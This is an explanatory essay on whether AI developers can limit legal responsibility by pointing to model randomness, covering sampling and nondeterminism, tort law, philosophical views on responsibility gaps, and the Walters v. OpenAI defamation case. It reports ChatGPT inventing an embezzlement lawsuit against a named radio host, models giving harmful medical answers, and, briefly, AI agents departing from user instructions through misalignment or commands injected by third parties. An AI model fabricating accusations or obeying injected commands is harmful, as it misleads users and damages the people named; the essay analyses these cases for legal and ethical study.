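# Model randomness as a defence: whether AI developers are responsible for outputs they say they cannot control

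## How models produce varying outputs, and what a damages claim must prove

The uncontrollability claim is the argument that a company should owe less, or nothing, when its AI model's output harms someone, because the company could not have predicted or prevented that output. Developers, the companies that train AI models, have made versions of this argument in lawsuits and in comments on proposed laws. It usually starts from the fact that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are stochastic, meaning the same input can lead to different outputs.

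Models do produce varying outputs, but this fact is more limited than it sounds. For it to matter in court, a developer has to connect it to something the injured person must prove or to a defence the law recognises.

### From scores to words

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

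pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. Lowering it widens the gaps between scores, so the top-scoring token has more of the probability, and raising it narrows them.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At temperature 0.5, the scores double before exponentiation, which raises the leading token's probability to 86.7%.

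| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Sampling introduces chance. At temperature 1, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.665, it outputs the most likely token; if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, the second most likely; and if it is higher, the third. The program then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation. Because each step takes the earlier tokens as input, a one-word difference can lead to very different answers. A model's output distribution for an input consists of the probabilities of all the complete outputs it could give. Training shapes this distribution by setting the scores.

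The random draw matters more when a model takes actions as well as writing text. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a toy customer-service agent that can look up an order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. It denies the request less than 0.1% of the time at temperature 0.5, 1.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 2. The model's scores for the four actions stay the same, so changing the temperature alone changes the frequency of the harshest action about a hundredfold.

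Other settings exclude the least probable tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and gives the rest a probability of zero. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, as few as are needed for their combined probability to reach a chosen total. The deployer, the company that offers the model to users, can sometimes choose these values, but not always. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature, top-k or top-p on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error.

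The random numbers used in sampling come from an algorithm. Unlike rolls of a physical die, they can be reproduced by restarting the algorithm from the same starting value, called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal warn against treating "stochastic" as meaning "unrepeatable", and supply a script in which two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early model, start from the same seed and should sample identical text.

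### Why answers vary even at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the program always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. In practice the same input still often gives different outputs, even though no token is drawn at random. Cohere's *Temperature*, a documentation page from a company that sells language models to businesses, says the output should be the same each time.

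The best-known test is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on Feynman's place of birth, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City".

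The cause is how servers do arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost tied, a small change can switch which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer follows from the new token. When the Thinking Machines engineers rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

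The fix slowed processing. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with the fix instead of 26. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes a larger slowdown, in which adding a single request that needed repeatability to a busy server cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why companies at the time used repeatable serving mostly for debugging and verification.

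The slowdown from making outputs repeatable has shrunk considerably within the year. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports repeatable serving of two open models at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, likewise describes batch-independent routines with minimal overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability "a *tractable engineering problem* rather than a fundamental limit", and the newer measurements support that view. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), however, argues that variability is valuable in itself and that forcing it out does harm.

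Rounding occasionally changes the answer a user receives. Xin and colleagues found that a change in server load alone altered a model's answer on 33 of 1,319 school-level maths problems, or 2.5%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a significant effect on tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1. Rounding can therefore tip a model between two continuations that were both likely, but it is a poor explanation for a dangerous output that was supposed to be almost impossible.

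### Repeatable and wrong

Removing randomness from a model does not make it accurate. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) gives a medical example of hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact. The researchers asked two versions of Meta's Llama 3 about a woman 28 weeks pregnant, with fever and joint pain, whose doctors are testing for Lyme disease, and shuffled the order of the possible answers. One version changed its answer with the order. The other chose tetracycline every time, a drug that, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy. A benchmark that asks the question only once would score both mistakes the same, although only the first version's mistake involves chance.

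Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted the errors that models repeat. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers to each at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. Larger Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. These models are old, so the counts don't show what current systems get wrong, but the distinction between the two kinds of error doesn't depend on the counts. A developer cannot blame a self-consistent error on random sampling, and could have found it by asking the question once and checking the answer.

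Such errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues used this finding to build a better error detector, which uses internal signals from a second model as well as the first.

### Five meanings of "uncontrollable"

A developer who says that it cannot control a model's output may mean any of five things, and they are easy to run together.

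A developer who says it cannot control an output may mean that the output was randomly sampled. This is the weakest sense of the claim, because the developer or deployer chose to use sampling and can adjust or remove it. One reason to keep it is that greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, but that makes sampling a design decision with benefits and drawbacks, like any other.

A developer who says it cannot control an output may mean that nobody can predict a single output. That is usually correct, but the developer can still know very well how often a given kind of output occurs. Ganesh and colleagues ran the older model GPT-NeoX-20B on a set of medical questions under different prompt formats. The format changed its answer to 52% of the questions, yet its overall accuracy stayed at about 29%, give or take 0.4 of a point. Suppose a model makes a false accusation once in 10,000 answers.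 Its developer can expect about 100 false accusations in a million answers, even though it cannot say in advance who will be accused.

A stronger version of the defence is that the error rate cannot reach zero. This is partly because the softmax formula uses exponentials, which are never zero, so every token keeps some probability. Top-k sampling can exclude unlikely tokens at a given step, but it does not eliminate false sentences, because they use the same ordinary words as true ones. Still, an error rate above zero could mean one failure in a hundred or one in a hundred million. Responsibility depends on controllability, meaning how far a developer can change how often a model produces a given kind of output, and the fact that some errors will remain does not settle that.

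Models are also opaque. A developer can inspect every multiplication inside its model and still be unable to explain why one answer scored higher than another. Tan and colleagues suspect that self-consistent errors come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they leave the causes to future work. They could still count the errors. Not knowing why a failure occurs makes it harder to fix, but it doesn't prevent anyone from measuring it or testing whether a change to the model made it rarer.

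Finally, a developer may mean that the user steered the model. The user's words are part of the input, and they can change the output unintentionally, as when someone lists the options in a different order, or on purpose, as when someone tries to trick a model into giving forbidden instructions. Control is shared between the developer, who trained the model, the user, who typed the prompt, and the deployer, who may have added instructions. Unlike the other four senses, this one points to another person whose conduct might have caused the harm, which has legal consequences.

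### What a plaintiff must prove

In the United States, someone who wants damages for harm from a model will usually sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The details vary by state, but the most important claims are negligence, product liability and defamation.

Negligence is failure to take reasonable care. California judges instruct juries from a standard text, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), under which the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. Lawyers usually break this down into four elements:

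- duty, a legal obligation to take care;
- breach, a failure to meet the standard of care;
- causation, the link between the breach and the injury;
- damage, the injury itself.

Foreseeability, roughly whether a reasonable person would have expected this kind of harm, means something different for duty than for breach and causation. On duty, the judge considers whether a general category of conduct is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. On breach and causation, the jury considers the particular defendant and the particular injury. A developer's inability to foresee the exact sentence its model would produce therefore counts for little on duty, but it can count for more on breach and causation, especially when the failure is rare.

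California law also limits which harms can support a tort claim. In a 2019 case over a gas leak, the state's Supreme Court held that the gas company had no tort duty to guard against purely economic losses, as distinct from injury to people, their reputations or their property. A user who loses only money by following a chatbot's bad advice might face the same obstacle.

Product liability starts from the condition of the product. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints the main provisions. The 1965 rule makes a commercial seller liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller "has exercised all possible care". That is strict liability. The 1998 version sorts defects into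 three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker's care is no excuse.
- A design defect exists where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists where reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out has the same result.

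Claims about design and warnings are close to negligence because they depend on what was "foreseeable" and "reasonable". Liability for manufacturing defects is stricter, so how a defect is classified can matter a great deal. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court set aside a verdict for a truck owner because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications or "planned output". The court reasoned that, without that question, the jury might have blamed the design, and a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative.

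A language model's intended output is hard to identify. If the developer intended a program that draws from a distribution, then a false answer with a 1% probability is consistent with the design, and the plaintiff has to show that a better design was available. If the developer intended a truthful assistant, the false answer is more like a manufacturing defect, such as a loose bolt in a new truck. The first reading fits how engineers describe these systems, while the second is closer to what customers think they are getting.

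A court may first have to decide whether an AI system is a product at all. In May 2025, before any trial, a federal court in Florida allowed claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025) reports that the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design, rather than in its ideas or expression. A plaintiff who proves a defect must still prove causation and damage, and Open Casebook points out that products that operate exactly as they should can injure people too.

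Defamation law protects reputation. The plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant made a false and damaging statement of fact about them, communicated it to at least one other person, and was at fault, and that the statement caused harm, which the law presumes in some cases. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Because actual malice is a state of mind, a plaintiff who has to prove it in a case about a chatbot's output will probably have to show that people at the company had it.

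### Denying an element and raising a defence

A defendant can answer any of these claims by denying an element. The plaintiff must prove each element, normally as more likely than not, so the defendant wins if the jury finds the evidence on breach evenly balanced. An affirmative defence instead relies on a further fact that defeats or reduces the claim even if the plaintiff has proved every element, and the defendant must prove that fact.

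Most forms of the uncontrollability claim deny something the plaintiff must prove. A developer that says "We could not have expected this" is denying breach or causation, and one that says "No available version of the model would have avoided it" is denying that there was a reasonable alternative design. The model's opacity can help the developer even if its lawyers never raise it, because the plaintiff has to show what went wrong. In Texas, a malfunction alone is generally not enough, as the court said in *Ledesma*. The plaintiff must identify a specific defect with competent evidence and rule out other causes, and for a language model the developer holds most of that evidence.

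Blaming the user is more likely to be a defence. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions (CACI 14–01)* list a third party's intentional wrong or crime as an affirmative defence where it displaces the defendant's negligence as the cause of harm. A developer that raises this defence on the basis of a user's deliberate trickery must prove it. Where the plaintiff proves a manufacturing defect, the developer cannot defeat the claim by showing that it took every care and foresaw nothing, because the claim does not require proof of carelessness.

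## The main positions on whether randomness limits responsibility

When a developer says that it could not have controlled an output, a judge has to fit that claim into the rules on negligence, product liability or defamation. Those rules leave room for disagreement, and much of it comes from different views about whether people should answer for things they could not predict. There are three main positions:

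- Limited responsibility: a developer should owe less, or nothing, for an output that it could not foresee or prevent.
- Full responsibility: a developer should answer for every harmful failure of its model, because it chose to sell something that fails at a rate it knows or could measure.
- Responsibility for achievable control: a developer should answer for failures that available methods would have prevented, and not for the rest.

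Few writers defend every premise of any of these positions, and some hold parts of two.

### Limited responsibility

The argument for limited responsibility treats control as a condition of responsibility:

1. People should answer only for outcomes they could control, which means outcomes they could foresee and prevent.
2. A developer cannot foresee or prevent a particular output, because the model samples from a distribution and nobody can check every possible output in advance.
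3. The output also depends on a prompt that the user wrote, often after reading a warning that the model makes mistakes.
4. Some errors will remain whatever the developer does.
5. So a developer that warned its users should not answer, or not fully, for a particular harmful output.

Defence lawyers have turned this into specific legal arguments. Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, lists defences for a company whose chatbot makes a false statement about someone. One is that hallucinations are "not the result of human choice or agency" and so cannot meet an intent standard such as actual malice, because nobody at the company decided to make the statement or even knew about it. The firm also argues that a user who keeps prompting the model actively participates in creating the statement, and that no reasonable reader would take the output as fact given the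 many warnings.

The point about human choice is strong where the plaintiff has to prove a state of mind, but much weaker in negligence, because people at the company chose how to train the model, how much to test it and when to release it. The warnings also count against premise 2, because a company that tells users its chatbot may produce false information about people has evidently foreseen that risk, even if it could not have named the people affected.

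Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gives the philosophical version. Matthias holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts about what they are doing and can choose between suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down their own house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

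Machines that learn do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an expensive meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay, and the building's staff had no control over it either. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can justly be blamed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The developer cannot predict what the agent will do, and neither can the user, because the agent may depart from the user's instructions through error, misalignment or commands that a third party has slipped into its input.

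Matthias's lift suits his argument better than a chatbot would, because it keeps learning after it is sold. The model behind a chatbot usually stays the same between releases, so its developer can test the same model that people will use. His argument still applies to chatbots in part, because neural networks are opaque and users will put them in situations the developer never tried.

Matthias considers the reply that developers can predict failure rates. In a footnote he grants that a manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts work within 1% of their best performance, but says this is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. Another of his examples suggests that error rates do matter to responsibility. A programmer designs a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images and makes it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which leads to more false alarms.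 Matthias excuses the programmer for the false alarms because the programmer did everything possible to prevent the more dangerous error. Since the programmer never had control over any single diagnosis, this excuse depends entirely on how well the programmer managed the two error rates. A programmer who had carelessly left the program missing many cancers could not use it.

### No control over the outcome

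A case without AI shows what is wrong with premise 1. Suppose a man shuts his eyes, fires a gun into a crowd and kills someone. He could not foresee whom the bullet would hit, or whether it would hit anyone, and he could not stop it once he had fired. If responsibility required control over the particular outcome, he would not be responsible for the death. Hardly anyone would accept that, because he controlled whether to fire and knew that firing was likely to kill somebody. He would be just as responsible if he had used a random number generator to aim the gun.

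The gunman is an easy case, though, because he takes a huge risk for no good reason. A developer offers something useful that occasionally does harm, which is more like driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, compare a drunk driver with a sober one. Neither can avoid the crash at the moment it happens. The drunk driver is to blame anyway, because he could have prevented it before he drank or got into the car. The sober driver was careful but had the sun in her eyes. She too knew that driving sometimes kills people, but she is not to blame because, unlike the drunk driver, she did not expose others to an unacceptable risk.

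The gunman and the two drivers all lacked control over the particular injury, yet only the sober driver is blameless. Lack of control over a single outcome therefore cannot by itself settle who is responsible. A developer that likens itself to the sober driver has to show that the risk was acceptable when it released the model.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply this to machines by tracing blame to what people did earlier. The people who designed, built or regulated a self-driving car may have been nowhere near the crash, but if an engineer's negligence caused it, the engineer is indirectly to blame. They give a similar answer to the worry that companies will use autonomous machines to escape blame. Someone who sets up a machine to do wrong so that nobody will be responsible is responsible for setting it up.

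Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also claim, more boldly, that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to assign it, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible, so blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to assign. This argument is less persuasive. It works against a gap defined as fitting blame that nobody can bear, but someone who shares Matthias's worry can say instead that AI will cause more harm for which nobody is to blame. That claim is coherent, and they agree that blameless accidents happen.

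Other philosophers disagree about whether technology creates responsibility gaps. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* also denies that it does, while Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that it does and argues that some gaps are welcome. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, say that AI can create a real gap in blame, but that large organisations created such gaps long before AI, whenever many people each contributed a little to a bad result. They think unpredictability can count against those who deploy a system. For example, a car company manager who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, is to blame for that decision. They are less sure about the people who develop the technology, who often have little say in what managers do with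 it. That is a fair excuse for an individual engineer, but not for a company that both trains a model and decides to release it.

### Full responsibility

The sober driver is not to blame, but somebody still has to bear the cost of her accident. The argument for full responsibility is that a company in her position should pay:

1. The developer shapes the output distribution through training and decides to release the model.
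2. It knows how often the model fails, or could find out by testing.
3. It profits from the activity that produces the failures.
4. A business should bear the harm that it predictably causes to others, as a cost of doing business.
5. So the developer should answer for each harmful failure, whether or not it could have prevented that one.

This position does not depend on blame, so it mostly avoids the difficulties that Matthias raised. Its legal form is strict liability. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* contrasts this with negligence, where a court considers the foreseeable risks, how serious the harm could be and how burdensome the safeguards would have been.

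In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) gives figures for premise 2. Tests found mistakes in about 10% of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, so Schneier calculates that it produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary, and Schneier says that most of the errors are benign. But even a hundredth of it would be 160 wrong summaries a second, so Google can expect some of them to do harm.

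Schneier also argues that if a company is liable for the mistakes of its human writers and doctors but not for those of an AI, it has a reason to replace the people even where the AI is worse. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, argues that a company should be liable for its chatbot's advice if the same advice from a human would create liability. MacCarthy's reason is that chatbots have no independent agency and so cannot be responsible themselves. Crowell & Moring start from much the same fact, that no human chose the words, and reach the opposite conclusion. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, sides with MacCarthy and wants US courts to hold the companies responsible for the harm.

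The comparison with human workers does not establish step 5, however. A doctor who gives wrong advice is not automatically liable for malpractice, because careful doctors make mistakes too. Treating a chatbot like an employee would stop a company from using the AI as an excuse, but the plaintiff would often still have to show that the advice fell below some standard of care. Strict liability depends on accepting premise 4 on its own merits, and a developer could object that users share in the model's benefits as well as its risks. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of AI agents commercially unworkable.

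Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can have a moral duty to answer for harm even when nobody is at fault. Kiener borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous for the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him. According to Kiener, the driver owes the family an explanation of what he did and an assurance that he took care, because he caused a type of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. That obligation covers hitting pedestrians in general, so it doesn't matter that he could not have foreseen this accident.

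Applied to AI, Kiener's view makes many people answerable at once, since engineers, testers, executives, regulators and users may all have contributed to a harm they were supposed to guard against. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility and thinks it creates a problem, because questioning everyone is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary. Kiener also distinguishes answering for a harm from paying for it, and allows that someone who took due care may not have to compensate the victim. A careful developer could therefore owe only an honest explanation of how it tested the model and why it released it.

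### Responsibility for achievable control

The remaining position makes the developer's responsibility depend on what it could have done about the failure rate:

1. A developer cannot control a single output, but it can change how often its model produces a given kind of output.
2. People should answer for risks that they could reasonably have reduced, and not for risks that nobody could have reduced.
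3. Available methods would prevent some harmful outputs and leave others.
4. So the developer should answer for the failures that those methods would have prevented, and not for the rest.

Simpson and Müller took a version of this position in a 2016 paper, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. Bridges and buildings occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and we accept this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller say the same about intelligent machines, provided the tolerated rate of failure is "as low as technologically feasible" and the machines reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person affected.

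Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that designers, manufacturers and regulators have a related duty to close "control gaps". On their definition, a machine has a control gap when it has less control over what it does than it ought to have. Their standard is acceptable risk, as it was in Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023). This can be stricter than feasibility. If the best model anyone can build still gives lethal medical advice too often, Simpson and Müller's standard would seem to excuse its developer, whereas on Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view nobody should use it for medical advice. They add that we may reasonably expect more of machines than of people, because we forgive some flaws that are part of being human.

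Someone also has to judge what is feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that, under this standard, engineers will make that judgment, and they may honestly believe they did all they could when an informed outsider would disagree. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to medical negligence, where courts have been moving away from relying only on what other doctors consider proper, partly because professional opinion can reflect the profession's interests. The danger seems greater with AI, because the developer usually knows far more than a court about which methods exist and what they cost.

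The nearest thing to an official statement of this position comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. In July 2026 it issued a non-binding statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that the taskforce treats autonomy, which includes unpredictability, as the key characteristic of AI. If unpredictability alone were an excuse, it would therefore apply to every AI system. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The words "of the kind" matter because a developer that could not foresee a particular act may well have foreseen others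 like it.

The taskforce is easier on developers in other situations. It thinks they are unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) says that some output from a foundation model, a general model that other companies build products on, will inevitably be unpredictable and hence unforeseeable. It also reports the taskforce's comparison between an autonomous AI and a child, whose deliberate acts usually do not break the chain of causation between an adult's fault and the harm. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* says that a company that makes a narrow tool for reading medical scans may owe a duty of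 care if it should have known that harmful errors were likely and that radiologists would struggle to spot them.

Some invented numbers show how the three positions differ. Suppose again that a model makes 100 false accusations in a million answers, and that an available training method would cut this to 20. In their purest forms, and assuming that the developer warned its users, the positions make it answer for the following numbers of accusations:

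| Position | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Limited responsibility | 0 of 100 | 0 of 20 |
| Full responsibility | 100 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Responsibility for achievable control | 80 of 100 | 0 of 20 |

The last row is hard to apply because nobody can tell which 80 accusations the method would have prevented. Each of the 100 people can show only an 80% chance that it would have prevented theirs. That might be enough for a court that asks what is more likely than not. If the method would have prevented only 40, each person's chance would be 40%, and they might all lose, although the developer could have spared 40 of them. The taskforce's members seem aware of this kind of difficulty, since the Law Gazette reports their view that "liability gaps" may emerge over proving causation when autonomous systems make decisions.

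### Where the positions part

Supporters of all three positions can agree that sampling is random and that no model is free of error. They part on four questions:

1. How far can developers shape the output distribution? If training hardly affects how often a model produces a harmful output, there is little achievable control to answer for, and the developer's claim that it could not have prevented the output is mostly true. If training can cut the rate tenfold, a developer that didn't bother is more like the drunk driver.
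2. What remains after they try? Full responsibility leaves the developer to pay for the remaining failures, and responsibility for achievable control leaves the victims to bear them. The choice matters little if almost nothing remains, but a great deal if the remaining failures are common or deadly.
3. Does the law require control of the single event or of the rate? Matthias looks for control of the event and finds none. The taskforce's "acts of the kind" and Kiener's types of harm are both broader than a single event.
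4. Which rule rewards investment in control? Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm, which is a serious problem for limited responsibility. Full responsibility rewards every reduction in failures, including those from methods that nobody has invented yet, but it may also drive useful services off the market. Responsibility for achievable control rewards a developer for adopting known methods, yet a developer that discovers a better one may raise the standard that it then has to meet. English law may already have a small problem of this sort. A&O Shearman reports the taskforce's view that a company may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has previously sent out software updates to address risks of harm.

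## Lawsuits over invented facts and copied text

Defamation cases have given American courts an early test of the uncontrollability claim. A chatbot that accuses a real person of an invented crime is making the kind of mistake that developers say they cannot fully prevent. OpenAI won the best-known of these cases in 2025. Google failed to get a similar case dismissed in 2026, but the judge had almost no evidence yet and a much easier question to answer.

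### The lawsuit that ChatGPT made up

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the group's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he pasted parts of it into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new chat and entered only a link to the complaint. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access and first answered that it could not read the document. Riehl entered the link again, and it summarised a different case, in which the foundation's treasurer had embezzled its money. After one more try, it named Mark Walters, a radio host who had been Riehl's friend for more than ten years, as the defendant.

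In fact, Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzling from it. ChatGPT went on to produce the text of a complaint against him. Riehl found nothing online and asked the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the claims were all made up. Riehl never published the story, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation a month later.

The day after the original chat, Riehl and Walters each entered the same prompts again, and neither got any mention of Walters. OpenAI's lawyers later stressed that there was no evidence of ChatGPT ever repeating the error. That is fair if "the error" means naming Walters. But when Riehl again pressed on past the warning, ChatGPT described another supposed lawsuit with different parties, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023). Two retries are too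 few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that the model was prone to inventing lawsuits when someone insisted that it read a link it couldn't open, and a tester could have discovered that without knowing about Walters.

### The word "probabilistic"

In November 2023 OpenAI asked the Georgia court to dismiss the case. Its lawyers wrote, "By its very nature, AI-generated content is probabilistic and not always factual." They also quoted OpenAI's terms of use, in which the company attributed possible errors about real people to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" and told users to check the output.

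The lawyers used this point against several parts of Walters's claim. They argued that someone who knows how ChatGPT works and has seen the warnings will not take its output as fact. Randomness adds little to that argument, because a program that gave the same unreliable answer every time would deserve just as much suspicion. The argument depends on whether readers know that the answers are unreliable.

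OpenAI also denied that it had published anything. In defamation law, publishing means communicating a statement to another person. OpenAI questioned whether the output of a "probabilistic" tool was a statement at all, and compared ChatGPT to a word processor's spellcheck. Its main precedent was a case about exam software that had allegedly caused Georgia's bar to wrongly tell some applicants that they had failed. A federal appeals court held that the applicants had no defamation claim against the software's maker.

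Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* interprets OpenAI as suggesting that probabilistic outputs can never be factual assertions. If so, the argument goes too far. Riehl saw finished sentences accusing a named man, Walters, of a crime, and they would have read the same whether a person, a fixed rule or a random draw had produced them. The accusation also came from the model, since Riehl had only asked about a lawsuit against an attorney general.

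OpenAI had a stronger argument on actual malice, which Walters had to prove if he was a public figure. Its lawyers wrote that a language model cannot determine whether a particular output about a particular public figure is true. But actual malice depends on what people at the company knew, so OpenAI's better argument was that nobody there had seen the output before Riehl did. That would also have been true if the model always gave the same output for the same prompt.

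Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion in January 2024. She gave no detailed explanation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* notes, so her view of the argument about probability is not public.

By November 2024, when OpenAI asked for summary judgment, its lawyers had stopped using the word. (A court can grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.) They even quoted the sentence from the terms of use without its opening phrase about probability. They relied more on what Riehl had known and on an expert, Christopher Jules White.

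White wrote in the report that all the major language models then available to the public could produce false information, and that OpenAI had "gone to great lengths" to reduce the problem, partly by training on human feedback. White said it was "nearly impossible to predict and prevent every possible way" a model might make such an error. White added that it was not technically feasible to check each answer for accuracy while the model was writing it, and that trying to do so would undercut the benefit of getting new text in seconds.

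This evidence is narrower than it looks. Carmakers have to fit working brakes even though nobody can prevent every kind of crash. White's account of human feedback also shows that OpenAI had some control over how often its models made things up. Walters did not call an expert, who could have asked how often GPT-3.5 Turbo invented the contents of documents it couldn't open, and what it would have cost to make the model keep refusing, as it had on Riehl's first attempt.

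### Why Walters lost

Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, relied instead on OpenAI's admissions to show that it knew ChatGPT made things up. The company repeatedly told users so, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said publicly that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody on Earth. Walters argued that keeping the product online with that knowledge was reckless. He also objected to the idea that OpenAI could escape liability because no human had written the words, since a company could then release a machine that produced lies and never be liable for them.

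Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog quotes the decision at length. She gave these grounds:

- The output had no defamatory meaning. Riehl had seen the disclaimers, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and was asking about a lawsuit newer than the model's training data. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it, and Riehl himself did not believe it.
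- Walters had not shown negligence. He offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or that OpenAI had fallen short of them.
- Walters was a public figure, at least on this subject, and had not shown actual malice. OpenAI had tried to avoid such errors and had warned users about them.
- There were no damages to award. Walters said under oath that he was not claiming to have been harmed. He had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can get punitive damages, and he could not get presumed damages without actual malice.

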